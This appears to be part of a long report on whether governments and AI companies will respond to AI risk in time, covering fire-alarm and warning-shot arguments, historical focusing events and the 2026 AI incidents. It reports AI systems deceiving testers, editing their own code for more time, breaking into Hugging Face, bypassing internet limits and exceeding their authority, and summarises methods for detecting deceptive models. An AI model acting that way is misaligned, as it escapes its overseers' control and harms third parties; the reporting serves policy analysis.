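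If each of three students independently had a 75 percent chance of reporting the smoke, at least one would report it in about 98 percent of groups (1 − 0.25³). In the experiment, someone reported it in only three of eight groups, or 38 percent. The samples were small, but Yudkowsky had read several replications and variations and found the effect unmistakable.

He thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each one tried to seem calm while glancing at the others, who seemed calm for the same reason. In his view, a fire alarm gets people to leave even though most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is. Everyone hears the alarm and knows that everyone else has heard it, which philosophers call common knowledge, so each person can leave without embarrassment.

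Yudkowsky claims that no such moment will come for AGI until somebody has built it. He accepts that there will be warning signs, but thinks people will always be able to argue about them. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general intelligence. Leading researchers had published articles saying they would believe AGI was close only once they could see how to build it with their current tools, no longer found their work difficult, and were impressed by how intelligent an AI seemed in conversation. Yudkowsky thinks that by the time all this is true, it will be too late for a warning.

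He also doubted that the experts who called AGI distant had any real model of progress. At a conference, he asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave hesitant answers. In a survey of 352 researchers published in 2017, estimates of when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people depended heavily on the wording. The estimate was 121 years when the question was about automating every occupation and 44 years when it was about every task. Readers of the essay pointed out that the researchers asked about occupations had just answered a series of questions about particular jobs. They may have put "all occupations" very late to stay consistent with those answers.

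MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced the essay by quoting its closing lines, in which Yudkowsky tells readers that they can either act despite their uncertainty or wait to act until it is too late to help much. Some of the essay's predictions now look wrong. He expected prestigious heads of AI research groups to keep ridiculing the fear of extinction until the end, but three of the best known signed the May 2023 statement. His main claim has held up better, since the statement made the fear respectable without producing agreement on how close the danger was or what to do about it.

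### Do fire alarms work like that?

Katja Grace (2021), who researches the future of AI at AI Impacts, agrees strongly with about half of Yudkowsky's essay, but not with his account of alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a participant seated with actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another film, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go, then moved quickly. Ten people died in a 1979 fire at a Woolworths in Manchester, all in the restaurant. Witnesses described customers who wanted to finish their meals, though Grace isn't sure how much this explains.

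Grace suspects that when fire alarms do get people to leave, they do so for several reasons. Alarms wake people who are asleep and make an unbearable noise, and an authority, such as a university, will often make trouble for anyone who stays. An alarm also gives nervous people something to point to besides their own nerves, and evidence about AI can do the same. Worrying about AI is less embarrassing if one can cite a survey in which the median machine-learning expert put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at about 5 percent. Such evidence can help one person at a time, so people need not all become free to act at the same moment.

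She thinks groups normally escalate their response to danger gradually. For example, one person asks whether the others can smell anything, another thinks it might be smoke, and a third gets up to look. Concern about the ozone layer and recombinant DNA grew in roughly this way. A few scientists became worried and investigated, and others joined them. A 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences seems to have led several countries to ban the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, but the report itself was probably a result of earlier concern.

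Grace also questions whether embarrassment explains the experiment. Afterwards, the students who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it was not from a fire. They took it for steam, vapour from the air conditioning or, in two cases, a gas to make them answer truthfully. In a companion experiment, described in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), participants overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that only they could hear it, and others believed that one or four other people could hear it too. Nobody could see how anyone else reacted, so there was less reason to fear looking foolish. Even so, participants who thought others were listening were slower to report the seizure. Darley and Latané concluded that the presence of others made participants feel less responsible.

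These explanations cast doubt on different premises. If calm companions make people misread smoke, the experiment is a reason to doubt that people will believe what they see. If people recognise an emergency but fear embarrassment or leave the response to others, it is a reason to doubt that they will act on what they believe.

Grace writes that the process of escalation does not look obviously up to the challenge, and in a footnote she says she suspects that coordinated action on AI will come too late. She rejects Yudkowsky's view that the only options are to act now or wait for an alarm that never comes. She recommends following the evidence as it accumulates and correcting for the pressure to seem relaxed. This is better advice for someone who honestly doubts the danger, but it is only useful if the evidence accumulates slowly enough for people to act on it.

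### The Lemoine effect

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares later offered another reason why people might not believe the signs. In *The Lemoine Effect*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they are skeptical of the hope that an alarming event will shock the world into taking AI seriously. They think it more likely that no such event will happen, that one will come too late, or that the world will respond in a confused way.

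The Lemoine effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA model was sentient. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, the most easily alarmed person is always the first to raise an alarm about AI, and does so too early. Others correctly dismiss the alarm because the technology does not yet justify it. People then learn not to take the concern seriously, which makes it hard to raise again even when the technology has improved enough to justify it.

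Yudkowsky and Soares list several signs that people would once have counted as warnings, and in their view the world did nothing in response. Microsoft's Bing chatbot wrote about engineering deadly viruses and obtaining nuclear codes. OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude misled researchers who were testing them, and a research system from the company Sakana AI tried to change its own code to get more time for its task. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that these were small incidents with weak systems, and that nobody knows whether the models were scheming or only playing a part.

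The effect can't be as general as they say. Yudkowsky himself was among the first to warn that AI could cause extinction, at a time when it could do very little, and many people dismissed the warning. By 2023 hundreds of experts had signed a statement about the risk, so early ridicule did not end the concern. The effect is more plausible for specific signs, such as a model that lies during a test. A researcher who has seen this a hundred times without harm may not be alarmed the next time, even if the model is by then much more capable.

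### From belief to action

People could believe AI is dangerous and still do nothing. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, imagined this in a 2022 story about the coming decades. In the story, someone uses an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model founds a cult in an attempt to escape from its data centre, and a medical AI breaks into a large computing cluster. People are concerned each time, but they forget about it as quickly as they would forget an oil spill or a cryptocurrency scam.

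Stefan Schubert found this implausible. People understand oil spills well, he said, so one spill does not normally make them fear many more. He expected people to react quite differently to the harm in Hobbhahn's story, which comes from a new and poorly understood technology that grows more powerful every year.

Barnett thought the events of 2023 had strengthened Schubert's point. Besides the executive order and the extinction statement, there had been a safety summit in Britain, a hearing in Congress, talk of legislation and an open letter calling for a pause in building larger models. All this happened while AI was still relatively harmless and had hardly affected the economy. Barnett expected such reactions to continue because people think ahead and often listen to experts, will see AI's abilities grow over years, and naturally care about not being killed by AI.

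One reader suggested that AI forecasters had missed this because many belonged to a libertarian circle in the San Francisco Bay Area whose members expected nothing from government. Barnett replied that he broadly shared this background but still expected governments to regulate a frightening new technology by default, though not always thoughtfully. If the reader was right, forecasters' politics can shape what they expect governments to do, which would be a third cause of sleepwalk bias beyond the two Schubert gives.

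Three years later, Barnett's evidence looks mixed. President Trump revoked the executive order and signed a voluntary one in June 2026, and the G7 retreated from AI safety. But the European Union passed its AI Act, and the AI incidents of 2026 prompted new reactions from governments and companies. Barnett was right about his main point, that society would notice AI risk before AI had done much damage. He also expected rules to keep getting stricter as systems improved, but US policy has shown that attention can fade and that a new government can undo what the last one did.

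Yudkowsky and Soares judged governments more harshly. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, another page of their supplement, they wrote that as of August 2025 no government had come close to a serious response. Policymakers they met in Washington often believed the companies had their systems under control, while people in the industry told them regulation would solve the problem. They also cited Google's chief executive, who said that the risk of human extinction was "actually pretty high" but that a higher risk made humanity more likely to rally to prevent a catastrophe.

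His remark is close to Schubert's argument against sleepwalk bias, and it may be a reasonable forecast. But someone in his position can do a great deal about the risk himself. If everyone with such power expects others to rally, they are much like the participants who heard a seizure and believed that others could hear it too. Public pressure could force them to act, but according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, campaigners have not yet built a coalition broad enough to turn widespread anxiety and anger about AI into political action.

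Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" is a more general argument for expecting inaction. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers stored unencrypted. He argues that it will not become competent after criminals expose a hundred million of those numbers, because a country able to learn from the disaster would not have had such a system in the first place. The argument has some merit, but the year 2000 bug is a counterexample, though an easy case, because organisations that had put it off for years did repair their computers in the end.

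### Rules that miss the hard part

When he wrote the essay, Barnett was more worried about bad rules than about having none. He expected governments to regulate AI whatever campaigners did, and feared they would act hastily on inaccurate ideas of the risk. His example was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which the US Congress passed to stop people copying music and films illegally. The act also banned people from getting around digital locks, even when the copying was legal, and some critics think this discouraged cryptography research around the world. Barnett therefore advised campaigners to work on the quality of regulation rather than on general public advocacy.

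Barnett also asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still thought governments would not adopt. Habryka mentioned any tests that could handle deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well when tested but has other aims. Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent chance that the United States would adopt rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception. Examiners might run a model in a realistic simulation, use a second model as a lie detector, or look inside the first for hidden motives. They could also question the model after altering its internal settings, which Barnett compared to getting it drunk, or make many slightly different copies in the hope that an honest one would expose the others.

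The forecast has more than eight years left. The order of June 2026 does not fulfil it, because the order only requests voluntary submission. Even a law that did fulfil it might not provide much protection, because a government could make one of these methods compulsory in time and still miss a dangerous model if the method fails on the most capable ones. Barnett did not claim that any of the methods would be foolproof, only that regulators would probably require sensible precautions and improve them as evidence accumulated.

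Schubert had acknowledged that people may see a danger and act, but still fail because the problem is technically too hard. For AI, the hard problem is alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. An attentive society could also fail if one developer deploys a dangerous system while others hold back.

If alignment is hard enough, even a strong reaction changes little. Suppose a disaster has a 60 percent chance of happening if nobody acts, and action only reduces that to 50 percent. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20 percent chance of action will predict a 58 percent chance of disaster. If the true chance of action is 80 percent, the right forecast is 52 percent, so correcting a severe case of sleepwalk bias lowers the estimate by only six points.

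Barnett took this argument seriously. He wrote that alignment might be too difficult for any normal amount of regulation to be sufficient, though he saw no strong evidence for this. One reader replied that there was no strong evidence against it either. Barnett also thought society might not, by default, solve the problem of AI systems' values drifting over the long term. His optimism seems to depend partly on what he expects AI to do. In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, he wrote that it was more likely that no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. He expected AI systems with the wrong goals to seek legal rights and trade with people instead. By April 2024, his views had made him less likely to support heavy regulation, as he explained in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*.

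### Which premises are in dispute

Both sides agree that some signs of danger will appear early. Yudkowsky and Soares say that some already have, and they list incidents as examples. But they doubt that the signs will be clear enough, or that people can learn enough about strong systems from weak ones. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to about whether people will believe what they see. Grace expects belief to spread slowly and unevenly, without a decisive moment. Yudkowsky can accept most of that, because he denies only that people will agree in time.

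They disagree more about whether belief leads to action. Barnett expects governments to act by default, while Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to keep failing. The record since 2023 does not fully support either view, because governments did act but some then retreated.

The main dispute is about whether society will act adequately and in time. That depends on how difficult alignment is and how long society has to respond, and studying reactions to past dangers cannot answer either question. People who think that alignment is fairly easy and progress will be gradual can be optimistic even if government is slow and clumsy, while those who think that alignment is very difficult and that there will be only one attempt will expect disaster even if everybody is paying attention.

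## Warning shots, and what the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Many people who doubt that governments will deal with AI risk in time expect a shock to change that. Yudkowsky and Soares are skeptical that one would, and the events of 2026 are a partial test. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Companies, politicians and voters have since had several months to react.

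### What counts as a warning shot

A warning shot is a limited harmful or alarming event that shows a larger danger is real while there is still time to act. The phrase comes from the sea, where one ship fires ahead of another to make it stop. Unlike that shot, an AI accident isn't intended as a message, so people have to work out for themselves what it means.

In a near miss, serious harm almost happens, but luck or a safeguard prevents it. Anton Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, gives the example of an AI agent that orders pathogens from sellers who become cautious at the last moment. In a demonstration, researchers deliberately produce dangerous behaviour under controlled conditions to show that it can happen. In a catastrophe, large-scale harm does happen. The same event can fit more than one of these categories. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 was a catastrophe for people living nearby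 and a warning shot for every other country with nuclear reactors.

An event should count as a warning shot because of what it reveals, whether or not anyone acts on it. If only events that led to action counted, warning shots would lead to action by definition.

By this standard the July break-in was a warning shot. It began as a test but affected an outside company that had not agreed to take part. The larger danger is that people could lose control of far more capable agents. Even if the incident shows only that one company isolated its test badly, that company's failure to contain today's agents is a reason to doubt that it will contain stronger ones.

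### Focusing events and policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three mostly independent streams in policymaking: the problems officials pay attention to, the proposals specialists work on, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. Major change becomes possible when the three come together, a moment Kingdon called a policy window. A disaster can help open one by forcing officials to attend to a problem, but Kingdon thought it rarely did so alone and usually strengthened a concern people already had. Windows also tend to close quickly, so the people who succeed are mostly those who already have a proposal and can present it as the answer to the new problem.

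Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines shocks that he called focusing events. By his definition, such an event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals that greater harm is possible, concentrates the harm on one place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at about the same time. The last condition makes it hard for anyone to play the event down before others hear of it. Birkland compared several kinds of disaster in the United States and found that national policy changed less after hurricanes than after earthquakes, when an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to press for better policy. Hurricanes had no comparable community. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress took only 17 months to pass a law on oil pollution, but its members had been arguing about such a law since the 1970s.

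The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. The launch harmed nobody, but it proved that the Soviets had a rocket powerful enough to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. They had announced this in August, but the announcement had much less effect. President Eisenhower signed the law that created NASA less than ten months after the launch. Five weeks later he signed another that provided federal money for teaching science, mathematics and foreign languages.

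Much of this was ready before Sputnik. NASA took over the laboratories and roughly 8,000 employees of an aeronautics committee founded in 1915. The US Army already had a rocket that could probably have launched a satellite in 1956, and it launched the first American satellite within four months of Sputnik. Officials and members of Congress had also been planning federal scholarships. Opponents had blocked wider federal aid to schools for years, and it helped that supporters could now present their bill as a defense measure, the National Defense Education Act.

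In 1957, a West German company began to sell a sedative called thalidomide. Many pregnant women took it for nausea, and around 10,000 children worldwide were born with severe defects, often shortened or missing limbs. The United States largely escaped the catastrophe that Europe suffered, because Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the drug for the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking the manufacturer for better evidence of safety and never approved it. The American case was close to a near miss, although samples that the manufacturer had given to doctors still harmed some children.

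Most Americans learned of this from a newspaper story in July 1962, and President Kennedy signed a new drug law 87 days later. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on the drug industry since 1959 and already had a bill, which his opponents had weakened that summer. After the story, Congress strengthened it. Manufacturers now had to prove that a drug worked, and they could no longer start selling it simply because the agency had failed to object in time.

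The requirement to prove that drugs work had little to do with thalidomide, which was an effective sedative but an unsafe one, and the law had covered safety since 1938. Kefauver had also wanted to lower drug prices, but Congress left out most of those measures. The disaster led Congress to pass the parts of an existing bill that were politically acceptable, whether or not they addressed what had gone wrong.

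Sputnik and thalidomide are famous because so much followed from them. That makes them weak evidence of how often a shock leads to nothing, even when proposals are ready.

### Whether AI needs a crisis

Rapid progress towards global AI rules may become politically feasible only in a crisis, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026). Chatham House, a London think tank, published the paper in March, before the summer's incidents. The paper argues that a crisis can change what political leaders think they would gain or lose by acting, and can temporarily let some officials get around people who would normally block them. It compares three crises to see when these effects lead to lasting change.

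In the financial crisis of 2007–08, banks failed in all the major economies at once, so their governments had reason to cooperate. Officials understood how the trouble spread, and they could work through central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies. New banking rules followed, including the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the international Basel III standards.

WannaCry was malicious software that locked people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it responds to cyberattacks, but very little changed internationally, because no institution had the authority to act.

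Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. Yet Chatham House found that the pandemic led to few or no lasting international arrangements for handling similar threats. Governments disputed where the disease came from and blamed one another, and the World Health Organization had no enforcement power.

The think tank concludes from these cases that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules if nobody can deny the problem, all the major powers suffer about equally, people trust the experts in the field, and institutions for coordination already exist. Three cases can't establish that these are the right conditions, since the crises also differed in many other ways. But Covid-19 alone shows that even a very large disaster doesn't always lead governments to agree on rules.

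Some people who campaign on AI risk think governments can be moved to act without a disaster, and find it grim that others hope for one. They argue that politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake. A single AI incident, they say, could kill everyone, including the people in power, and might come without any smaller one first. They think leaders who understand this should treat AI as they would a possible war with a rival. They point out that governments grasped what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had exploded one. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament and disagreed only about the details.

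The nuclear example is good evidence that leaders can act on a danger they have never seen, but it gives little reason to expect restraint. The American government's first response was to build the bomb before Germany could, and both superpowers built up huge arsenals while the disagreement over details continued. Leaders who come to fear powerful AI may likewise decide that their own country must have it first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026) asks for a slower pace but rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

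Personal fear may also not be enough because someone can believe that a technology might kill them and still think it best to be the one who builds it. Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), yet his company continues to build it. He argues that the risk is not fixed and that careful developers can make it very small.

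### Small harms that may never come

Leicht thinks that people who count on a wake-up call have not thought hard enough about what it would look like. His most original reason is that good safeguards may stop small harms more reliably than large ones. Amateurs give up when an AI model refuses to help them, but a determined group will look for loopholes or steal the model, so the first harm anyone notices could be very serious.

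Suppose that, without safeguards, amateurs would carry out 100 small AI-assisted attacks and well-resourced groups would carry out two large ones. The first attack would be small about 98 percent of the time. If safeguards stop 99 percent of the small attacks and half of the large ones, one of each gets through, and the first is as likely to be large as small. The safeguards are still worth having, because they halve the number of large attacks. But with them in place, a government that waits for a small attack before acting has only an even chance of seeing one before a large attack happens.

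He also thinks near misses have little political effect because they rarely make national headlines. Harm that does happen may not be recognizable as caused by AI. After a cyberattack, people see the failed power grid first and learn only much later, if at all, that the attackers used AI. By then politicians may have tightened cybersecurity rules and turned to other issues. Job losses might never produce a shock if firms hire slightly fewer people each year.

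A shock could also draw attention to the wrong problem. Leicht imagines a faked video that sets off a stock market panic and leads to rules about faked videos. He expects the first shock to do the most to settle people's positions, so later, more relevant shocks would have less effect. France's Maginot Line is his example of a loud warning that led to the wrong defence. The French finished the fortifications in 1938, and the German army went around them in 1940.

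Leicht thinks policy groups can still make use of shocks. He wants them to get much better at tracing harm back to AI quickly, while people are still paying attention, and to ally with unions and others whose issue might come up first.

### Seven months of events and responses

In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Britain's minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament on 7 September that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators never intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had all reported such incidents.

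OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the break-in to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

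On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got around limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and by 25 September had announced a much wider pause in training its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer. If that is right, OpenAI took more than five days to respond. Reuters then reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

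| Event | Date recognised | Response | Days elapsed | Does the response bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training, 18 August | 29 | No, the company can reverse it |
| Agent gets around limits on internet access | 20 September | OpenAI announces a wider pause, by 25 September | 5 at most | No, the company can reverse it |
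| GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authority in internal tests | Not public | OpenAI shelves the October release, reported 28 September | Unknown | No, the company can reverse it |
| AI access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer | 18 June (date of the access) | Report to Australia, 10 September | 84 | No, it only informs |
| Summer incidents as a whole | 20 July | White House accord, 29 September | 71 | No, it is voluntary |
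| Summer incidents as a whole | 20 July | US midterm elections, 3 November | 106 | No, but they change who can pass laws |
| No single event | None | Anthropic announces a delay to its next model, 30 November | None | No, the company can reverse it |
| AI Security Institute's letter to the British prime minister | 29 November | The prime minister's statement and a new cabinet committee, 30 November | 1 | No |

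The day counts are only roughly comparable. The law had set the election date long before, so the 106 days don't measure how fast voters reacted. For the summer's incidents as a whole, the count starts on the day OpenAI identified its agents, though outsiders may not have known this at the time.

After OpenAI traced the July break-in, the White House agreed an accord in less time than the Medicare case took to reach Australia's government. Outsiders cannot respond to incidents they have not heard about, and for most of these the public depends on what the companies choose to disclose. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on these issues for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, complains that OpenAI has still not fully explained a hack in which a swarm of AI agents took over one of its research clusters. AI incidents often do not meet Birkland's condition that officials and the public learn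 of an event at the same time.

### Fast companies and reversible promises

OpenAI reacted within about a month in the first case and perhaps within days in the second. Forecasters who assumed that AI companies would carry on as if nothing had happened were wrong about at least these incidents, an error known as sleepwalk bias. But the reactions did not solve the problem. OpenAI's largest run went ahead on 28 August, and an agent got around its restrictions 23 days later.

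On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and said that no incident had prompted the decision. Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work and had fixed over 18,000 internal security issues. Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Derek Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. CNN's Lisa Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

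In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had become convinced of the need to slow down over the previous few months. The first reason he gave was how fast AI had advanced since about the summer. If he is right about his motives, he came to this view as a precaution, without needing a warning shot. But Anthropic had also reported incidents of its own that summer, so it is difficult to tell whether the incidents or the faster progress changed his mind.

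Amodei calls six weeks substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Investors did not seem to object, since Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares jumped. But a single day's trading, less than two weeks after the company's expected stock market debut, is weak evidence that caution benefits a company financially.

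Critics thought Anthropic was offering too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi called the company's safety standard "woefully inadequate" and doubted that setting an example justifies racing. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, replied to Amodei that laws are better than blog posts. Amodei largely agrees. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents his company's measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he wants binding rules because one company that ignored safety could endanger everyone.

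### Governments after the summer

The first formal result in Washington was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed on 29 September. According to the Associated Press, its measures include internal and external auditors to assess safety, and it left open the possibility of later regulation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in early December the White House's Super Intelligence Force told frontier developers to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, 93 days after the signing.

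A voluntary accord may still have some force, because companies that defy the White House risk losing its goodwill. Hashim and colleagues remark in passing that a proposed law requiring developers to get approval for each release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. But this informal control depends on the president, who can drop it as easily as he rescinded the 2023 executive order.

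Congress passed no AI safety legislation before the elections. In mid-September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a lack of consensus and a president still opposed to regulation. A day later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress' AI safety window is closing* that the legislative calendar left almost no time to act before the elections, although a few senators were still trying. In Kingdon's terms, people were paying attention to the problem, but the politics did not yet allow a law.

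The politics then changed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate, and that more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Wiblin ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the result. The exit poll question also combined AI with data centres, which many people may dislike for reasons unrelated to agents breaking into companies. An Associated Press poll in September found that 64 percent of Americans thought AI had been developing too fast, but a single poll can't show whether the summer's incidents had changed their minds.

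Wiblin thinks nothing did more to build support in Congress than the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone. If he is right, Leicht was too pessimistic about small events, because the July attack moved politicians even though it did little lasting damage that the public could see. Wiblin's account also suggests that a warning from a credible person can matter about as much as an accident, which partly supports the view that a disaster isn't necessary to prompt action.

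Congress had passed none of the three serious federal bills by 4 December. All three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities. It is also the only one with backing from both parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor.

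A president can veto any of these bills. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber, which Wiblin gives as 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for a bill, its supporters would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Several Republican senators have pushed for action on AI, so an override is not hopeless, but Wiblin guesses that it would take another event at least as shocking as the last. He thinks that event could be anything from a second incident that interrupts services people use every day to a pandemic caused by AI.

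He expects the politics after a severe event to be much less technical than they are now. More legislators who know little about AI would take part, the public might want companies punished, and supporters of action would need a simple message. He guesses that the message would be a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human abilities. Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar already have a bill to ban it. People who would prefer a more precise law therefore have good reason to write it beforehand, as Kefauver did.

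### Britain's response to a letter

On 29 November the two directors of the AI Security Institute briefed Prime Minister Andy Burnham on the growing risks of AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), the institute thinks current safety methods have "significant limitations" and sees no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. The next day, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the institute believed, but was not certain, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them.

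Burnham responded within a day to a forecast rather than a disaster, but his measures were weaker than his language. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists a cabinet committee on AI, four principles for an international agreement, and an offer to evaluate companies' models, but no bill on frontier AI. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20 to sign a "Manchester Compact" in November 2027, 16 months after the Hugging Face break-in. The compact's form is still undecided.

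A cyberattack had also disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions the week before. Burnham said that the attackers had used AI tools, while his office said more cautiously that the speed and nature of the attack suggested this. Leicht had worried that nobody would connect such an attack with AI until much later. The prime minister did so within about a week, but Leicht's other fear came closer to the truth, because the firmest commitments concerned cybersecurity in general. They included a review of every department's defences and a promise to pass a bill that requires essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

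Something similar happened in the United States in November, when a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive drew Congress's attention to the company's chip sales to China. The Associated Press thought the scandal had increased the urgency around AI in general. According to Lau and colleagues, its most immediate effect was a push to add limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Some of those limits may be sensible, but they would do nothing to keep an American company's AI agents under control. This is the kind of diversion Leicht predicted, though the bills of early December suggest it did not crowd out everything else.

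Chatham House's view is harder to test, because a lack of global agreement without a major crisis does not prove that a crisis would produce one. The July break-in had a clear cause, but its direct harm fell on one American company rather than on all the major powers. By the think tank's conditions, it should have led to some national change but little global agreement, much like WannaCry. That is roughly what happened, except that the United States agreed to set up an incident hotline with China.

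### How slow is slow?

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. By 4 December, 137 days after OpenAI identified its agents, neither the US Congress nor the British Parliament had passed a law on frontier AI in response. The thalidomide law took 87 days from the newspaper story to the president's signature, but Kefauver's bill was already before Congress, and Kennedy was willing to sign it. Creating NASA took almost ten months, the oil pollution law took 17, and the European Union needed 37 to approve its AI Act. Given these timelines, 137 days without a law is not yet a failure to respond.

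The SAFE AI Act may still be too slow for the danger. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could order emergency halts almost at once. If it became law in January 2027, most of its rules would apply from July 2028, two years after the break-in. The AI Security Institute found in May that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it would grow about 28-fold over those two years. Narayan told Parliament that the newest models were already well ahead of the trend.

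## When waiting for more evidence is reasonable

A government that has passed no law on frontier AI may be slow, or it may have decided that any law it could write now would be bad. Some people who want to wait think the danger is imaginary. The stronger case for delay is that even if the danger is real, people who act before they understand it will probably address the wrong problem and have trouble undoing the mistake.

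### What early rules can get wrong

The 2023 US executive order required companies to report models trained with more than a set amount of computation. At the time, developers made models more capable mainly by training bigger ones. By 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), more of the improvement came from refining models after their initial training and from letting them compute for longer before they answer. Letting a finished model compute for longer can make it more capable without adding to the training computation the order counted. Officials could at least revise the threshold.

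In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on catastrophic harm from advanced AI models, saying that AI rules had to rest on empirical evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his veto and an earlier letter in which Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress told him there was little scientific evidence of such harm. It also quotes Martin Casado, a technology investor, who wants new rules only once people understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. For example, restricting a model because it gives criminals dangerous instructions protects nobody if they can find the same instructions with a search engine.

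Early rules can also delay the benefits of AI, for example in medicine, or drive developers to countries with less oversight. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, accept both points, although they want governments to prepare for powerful AI now. They add that the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should prevent possible catastrophes without waiting for scientific certainty, is little help in deciding what to regulate.

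Policymakers also have limited attention. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* argues that they should for now spend most of their time on more urgent AI risks, while keeping the existential threat in view. Even people who want to pause AI development may have reason to wait. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which a later pause can be worth more than an early one. This could happen, for example, if safety researchers learn more from a month with a powerful system than from a month with a weak one.

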